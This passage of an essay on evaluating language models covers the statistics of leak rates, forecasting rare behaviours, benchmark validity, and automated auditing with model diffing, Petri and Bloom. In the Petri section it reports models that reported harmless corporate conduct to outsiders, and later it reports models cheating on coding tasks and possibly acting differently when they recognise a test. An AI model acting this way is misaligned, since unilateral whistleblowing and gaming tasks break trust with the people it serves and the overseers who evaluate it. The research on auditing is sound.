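The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is called the rule of three. For 109 prompts, the exact limit is about 2.7%, so a model that leaks in one of every 37 requests could still pass the test. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 random prompts without a leak, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million.

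Running each prompt 40 times doesn't lower the limit to 3/4,360, or 0.07%. If some prompts nearly always leak and the rest never do, the extra outputs add no information and the limit stays at 2.7%.

The rule also assumes that the test detects every leak. If readers notice only half of them, the limit doubles to about 5.4%. The rule also needs a yes-or-no judgement of each output, which researchers would have to get from people because Leak-Rate doesn't provide it.

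The rule of three doesn't hold for hand-picked prompts. If a model passed 109 prompts that seemed likely to leak, that would be encouraging, perhaps more so than passing 109 random ones. But how encouraging depends on how well the authors can guess which prompts leak, and the formula doesn't account for that.

### Kinds of leak that haven't appeared yet

A random sample can also show how much its list of leaks is missing. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among *n* observations, the estimated probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

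$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

We can see why by removing one observation from the sample and treating it as the next to arrive. It would be new only if no other observation were of the same kind, which is true for a proportion *N*₁/*n* of the observations.

Suppose a random sample of chatbot use contains 60 leaks. Of these, 20 give a person an animal's diet, 15 involve colours, 10 involve names, 6 involve jobs and 4 involve idioms. The other five are each the only one of their kind in the sample. Dividing these five by the total of 60 gives an estimate that about 8% of leaks in similar use would be of kinds that the sample missed.

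The 8% estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing, which could be two fairly common ones or thousands of rare ones. It also doesn't show whether the missing kinds are harmful. The estimate depends on how finely the researcher divides the kinds. If koalas and pandas count separately, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

For a hand-picked suite, the estimate mostly reflects how many prompts the author chose to write for each category. If the author writes several for every category and finds leaks in all of them, no category appears only once, so the formula gives a 0% chance of a new kind of leak, even if the author never thought of songs or idioms. If the author instead writes one prompt for each of 109 categories, the estimate could be 100%, even though both suites might miss exactly the same leaks.

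### Forecasting rare leaks from a small test

The rule of three uses only whether each output leaked, but a prompt with a 1% chance of leaking can still pass a single test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than were tested.

Their method first measures the probability *p* that the model shows a certain behaviour in response to each test request. It then takes the ten requests with the highest probabilities and calculates −ln(−ln *p*) for each. In the extreme tail, this number should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

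In an invented example, the riskiest request in 100 has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10% chance. If *p* is this chance, −ln *p* has halved from 4.6 to 2.3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a 32% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 56% chance. A test of 1,000 requests may show no failures, but its probabilities would still be evidence that the model will fail in wider use.

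The researchers tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on questions about behaviour such as seeking power. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried for misuse, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

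A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is more informative than a report of zero failures. The total risk can also be high even when no single request is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many requests.

Leakage would be harder to forecast. Unless researchers already know which words to look for, they would have to generate many outputs for each request and have people or another model judge them.

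The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the later ones. Jones and colleagues had a model write most of their test material, and they suggest that developers use past requests from real users instead. The 109 leakage prompts don't meet this assumption, because they were written to cause leaks and a chatbot's users don't send prompts like that. Extending a line from them would predict the strongest leak among thousands of similar prompts.

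### Does the score measure leakage?

A larger random sample won't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in nearly all. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the same papers, 17.1% used at least some random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. These figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two assessed the same paper.

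The original leakage study does better than many on this list. It defines leakage, reports statistical tests and compares its scores with human judgements. But it has no human baseline, while 32.4% of the papers in the review compared models with one.

Two of the kinds of validity that Bean and colleagues list are especially useful here. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing agree. The evidence for this is poor in the case of leakage, since the tuned Llama model that leaked most by BERTScore has a close successor that showed no detectable leakage in stories. Discriminant validity means that a test doesn't also measure something else. Leak-Rate falls short on this because copying words from the prompt also raises the score.

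*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking both properties through the correlations between tests. If Leak-Rate, the secret-word test and the gender test all reflect one general tendency to leak, models that score high on one should score high on the others. Scores on these three tests should correlate less with scores on a test of copying. Researchers can't calculate these correlations yet because they have run the tests on mostly different models, but they could start by running all four tests on the same 20 or 30 models.

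## Can a suite find associations that nobody thought to look for?

A suite can find associations that nobody thought to look for if researchers look at the answers before deciding what to test, but only associations that some prompt in the suite brings out. In a paired suite, the author has to suspect that koalas matter before writing the koala prompt and its control, so an association that never occurs to the author goes untested.

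### Proposing a difference, then testing it

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) start with existing prompts. They compare two versions of a model, such as those from before and after a developer's edit, to find side effects the developer didn't intend.

They first group the prompts by topic and have both versions answer them. For each topic, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version and writes a short description of how the two sets differ. A Qwen model then receives this description and answers to other prompts on the same topic. It isn't told which version wrote each answer, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original version. Writing and testing one description costs about nine cents.

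If the description captures a real difference, the original version's answers should get higher scores. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original version scores higher than one from the changed version, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two versions perfectly.

With so many descriptions to test, some would pass by luck, so Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the *p*-values of all *m* descriptions from smallest to largest and finds the last one, number *i*, for which

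$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\times 0.05$$

That description and all those before it pass. If only one of the 135 descriptions passes, its *p*-value must be at most 0.00037, but if ten pass, the limit for the tenth is 0.0037. This rule is meant to keep false discoveries to no more than 5% of the descriptions that pass, on average.

A description that passes helps tell the versions apart, but parts of it may be false. For example, Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. According to one description of the two models' answers about narcissism, the new version reasons step by step and brings up the Chinese Dream, a political slogan. This description had an AUC of 0.90, but the step-by-step reasoning could account for the whole score, so the claim about the slogan would need a separate test.

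The method can also miss rare associations, because GPT-5 has to identify them from 20 answers. An association that appears in 10% of a version's answers has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of the 20, but one that appears in 1% has only an 18% chance.

### Thirty-six planted personas

To check that the method works, Pope and colleagues planted differences between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and tried to recover them. They told one copy to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power, and gave the other no persona. They did this four times for each of 36 personas. The prompts came from the topics of the other 35 personas, so the Hindu persona had to be detected from answers about subjects such as gun rights and music. For instance, when asked about same-sex attraction, the model with the Hindu persona brought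 up the Vedas and Puranas.

A separate model judged whether each description that passed the test matched the planted persona. At least one description matched in every run, and on average 65% of the 35 topics led to a match.

The 65% is the stronger result. A run counted as a success if any of up to 35 descriptions matched, so a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of descriptions could produce a false recovery in up to 83% of runs. The judge agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

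Some of the topics are also more closely related than they sound. The 36 personas include people who want power, powerful positions, popularity and a large following, and a question about one of these desires can easily bring out another. And the planted differences were large, with an average AUC of 0.94, compared with averages between 0.58 and 0.74 in the real cases below.

The results for individual personas show how much the choice of prompts matters. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10% of the other topics, or three or four out of 35, probably because the model was reluctant to adopt that persona. Prompts about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the other personas, whereas prompts about conservative politics revealed 41%.

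### Ten edited facts and a drift to Albania

Pope and colleagues used ROME, a method that changes a model's weights to replace a single fact, to make ten edits to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One edit changed the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Another changed the place where Mohammad Naseem died to Tajikistan.

The edited model then began writing about Albania, Belarus and the USSR in unrelated answers. Given the start of a sentence about an American actor, it often described the actor as a political exile, a prisoner or the victim of an assassination. It also described a baseball award as a matter of political dissent.

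The usual tests would have given little sign of this. One standard test measures whether a model agrees with a statement by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next word. Across 135 categories of statement, the edits changed the probability of agreement by about 1.5 percentage points on average. For statements about neuroticism the change was half a point, yet the edited model had shifted from sympathetic personal stories to diagnoses and questionnaire items. The test can't detect that shift because it measures only the first word of the response. A check designed for edited models did better because it covers unrelated facts about similar subjects. The average score was 80%, which suggests some spillover but doesn't reveal that it involves Albania.

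This drift differs from semantic leakage because it comes from an edit to the model rather than a word in the prompt. Pope and colleagues suspect the Tirana edit. Repeating the experiment with only the other nine edits would test this. The Tajikistan edit is worth testing the same way, since Tajikistan was once part of the USSR.

Even this effect depended on the topic. The description about actors and political exiles had an AUC of 0.88 on the topic where GPT-5 proposed it, but only 0.56 on other topics. A suite with no prompts about entertainers might have missed the effect.

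Comparing two versions of a model also misses associations that both share, such as answering "eucalyptus" after a mention of koalas. To look for leakage, researchers could instead compare one model's answers to two sets of prompts, such as the same questions with and without an opening sentence about somebody's hobbies. GPT-5 could then propose how the answers differ, without anyone having to guess which words to look for.

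### Forgetting Harry Potter

The clearest example of how coverage can determine a conclusion comes from Pope and colleagues, who tested a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They used three collections of prompts: statements about values and personality (Persona), sentence openings from Wikipedia (BOLD), and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). This table shows the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

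| Change to the model | Persona, out of 135 | BOLD, out of 50 | TruthfulQA, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

An auditor who used only the Persona statements would have reported no side effects from removing Harry Potter, but with BOLD the same auditor would have reported that the model had become worse at completing factual sentences. According to the descriptions, none of which mentioned Harry Potter, the model left blanks, asked the user for the missing word or gave vague and incorrect answers, including about churches and careers in psychology.

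The difference makes sense because completing "John Zaremba was an American actor most" requires facts about a person, while saying whether it is important to be kind does not. Training a model to forget some names may also weaken its knowledge of others. The stricter correction for 135 descriptions doesn't explain the zero, because the average AUC across all the Persona descriptions, including those that failed, was 0.50.

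But the effect on BOLD was small, with an average AUC of 0.59 among the descriptions that passed. Detecting it depended on the scoring model as well as the prompts. Across the three collections, about ten descriptions passed when Qwen did the scoring, two with GPT-5 nano and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Qwen scored each answer without being shown which version had written it, so its results are hard to explain by luck. The other two models probably missed real differences, so an auditor using one of them could have chosen the right prompts and still found almost nothing.

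The prompts may also affect which change looks larger. Training on reasoning produced far more differences than the ten edits did on Persona, but fewer on BOLD. Different amounts of testing may explain some of this, since each description received 120 scores in the reasoning comparison, 200 for the edits and 400 for Harry Potter. Comparisons along a row of the table are therefore safer than comparisons down a column.

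### Real requests can miss a planted assumption

Using prompts from real users may help avoid an author's blind spots, but it does not guarantee that a suite will find an unexpected association. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 such prompts in a similar comparison of two models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither of the two methods they tried found the assumption, although the copy did show it when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?"

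One reason is that few requests seemed likely to bring out an assumption about gender: a model picked only 57 of the 1,000. The researchers collected 200 answers from each model to each of these 57 requests. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 promising requests, chosen from nearly 20,000, gave the same result. When asked for safety tips for a guidebook to Morocco, the trained copy did sometimes address the reader "as a woman", but it assumed a female reader in only 30% of its answers to that request.

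Scoring was also a problem here. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothes, "especially for women", but the judge counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

This result suggests that the planted assumption rarely shows in ordinary requests like these, but the search still missed a hidden assumption that a single question about a wedding could reveal. The same methods easily found changes that affect many answers. For example, they showed that a newer release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

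### Letting a model suggest the concepts

A model can also suggest what to test in a paired suite. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They showed a language model 30 applications for each task and asked what might influence a decision. For each concept it suggested, a model then made two edited versions of hundreds or thousands of applications, one with the concept more prominent and one with it removed. The researchers used a statistical test to compare how often the decision changed in each direction, correcting for the number of concepts.

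The researchers were looking for influences that a model doesn't mention when it explains its decision, so they dropped any concept that came up as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions. The remaining concepts included race and gender, which earlier studies had already found, and some less expected influences. In hiring, Alibaba's QwQ-32B accepted applicants who spoke Spanish 4.0 percentage points more often, although the job description didn't mention languages. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 27B favoured applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points.

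Changing one detail at a time is at least as hard for a model as for a human author. A check for edits that changed something besides the intended concept removed 42% of the candidates. Some odd combinations passed the check, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

Individual runs also miss some biases. In five runs on the same loan task, the method found a gender bias every time but a preference for fluent English only four times. When the researchers planted 40 secret biases through instructions, it found 34.

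Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't test a concept the model doesn't generate. This may be a serious limitation for detecting leakage, because the model generates details that could plausibly affect a decision, while the most obvious leaks come from details that shouldn't matter. For example, a model reading loan applications might never generate the applicant's favourite colour as a concept to test. Pope and colleagues' descriptions come from the answers instead, so Albania could appear on the list without anyone suggesting it.

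### From model-written statements to automated auditors

Language models have been writing test prompts for several years. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used them to write the Persona statements, with 1,000 for each kind of behaviour. This saves a great deal of work, but a person still chooses the behaviours, so 1,000 statements about agreeableness won't reveal an unexpected interest in, for example, Albania.

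More recent tools can base each prompt on the answer to the previous one. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user, simulates any software the tested model calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the resulting transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

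Petri's open-ended search found a good example of an unintended association. Anthropic had the tested models work inside fictional companies where documents revealed wrongdoing, and some models tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story. To help explain the behaviour, the researchers compared matched scenarios, changing one feature at a time. Telling the models less about their freedom to act reduced the reporting most, while making the company's leaders innocent or the wrongdoing harmless had smaller effects.

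Petri's first release had 111 instructions, which Anthropic considered too few to explore many unusual cases. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. It advises testing drafts of new instructions on a few models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, and dropping drafts that are unlikely to produce anything informative. This is sensible when the aim is to find problems, but it favors instructions that are likely to succeed, just as one might choose leakage prompts that seem likely to leak.

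Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for measuring a behaviour that researchers have already identified. The user specifies the behaviour, one model invents many scenarios, another acts them out with the tested model, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. In a test with ten planted quirks, Bloom distinguished the model with the quirk from the ordinary model in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often.

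Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit organisation that works on AI evaluation.

### Why the hit rate isn't the frequency

Adaptive search finds more cases because it concentrates on prompts that produce the behaviour, so its success rate doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

Suppose 2% of the requests to a chatbot mention both an animal and food, half of those lead to a leak, and no other requests do. The true rate is 1%, so a random sample of 100 requests would contain about one leak. An adaptive search that finds this leak might write 80 of its next 100 prompts about animals and food, and get 40 leaks. The hit rate is 40% mostly because so many of the prompts were about animals and food.

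In principle, researchers can correct for this by giving each prompt a weight. If *p(x)* is the probability of prompt *x* in ordinary use, *q(x)* is the probability that the search would choose it, and *y* is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from *n* prompts is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In the example, prompts about animals and food make up 2% of ordinary use and 80% of the search, so each leak has a weight of 0.02/0.8, or 1/40. The weights of the 40 leaks add up to 1, and dividing by the 100 prompts gives the correct rate of 1%.

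But nobody knows these probabilities for a real adaptive search. The auditor's next message depends on the tested model's last reply, so the chance of a given conversation differs between models. The example also assumes that the search's prompts about animals leak no more often than a typical user's, although a good search would pick the ones that leak most. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of prompts that the search never tries.

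Anthropic says Petri's scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the instructions could bring out the behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". Gupta and colleagues say the true frequency of the behaviours they measure is generally unknown. A Bloom conversation ends only when the behaviour appears or the turns run out, so the result depends on the evaluator's persistence as well as the tested model's habits.

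The choice of auditor changes the result too. Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios the same and changed the model that acted them out. The measured difference between an ordinary model and one with a planted tendency to grow ever more peppy was only about one point with GPT-5 as the auditor, compared with about six points with the other auditors. The model that writes the scenarios also matters. In a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions that leaned towards the Democrats than any other model.

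Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates, but an adaptive auditor uses different prompts for each model. Researchers could save the prompts that caused failures and give them to every model, but this would be unfair to the model they searched on, because the prompts were selected for making it fail. New prompts about the same behaviour would be fairer, and Bloom can give every model identical ones if the test needs only one question and answer.

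A model may also behave differently in an artificial conversation if it recognises the test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. This raised a measure of how well the audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but it didn't significantly change how often the tested models cheated on their tasks. That is mildly reassuring for this one behaviour, but the cheating rate still isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the audits concentrate on situations that invite cheating.

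An adaptive search also cannot supply the test requests for Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour, because it is designed to move away from ordinary use.

Once a search has found an association, though, its frequency is much easier to measure. Before anyone knew about the drift to Albania, a researcher would have had to read the edited model's answers and hope to notice something strange. Now a program could count the words "Albania", "Tirana" and "USSR" in its answers to a random sample of ordinary requests, and compare the count with the original model's.
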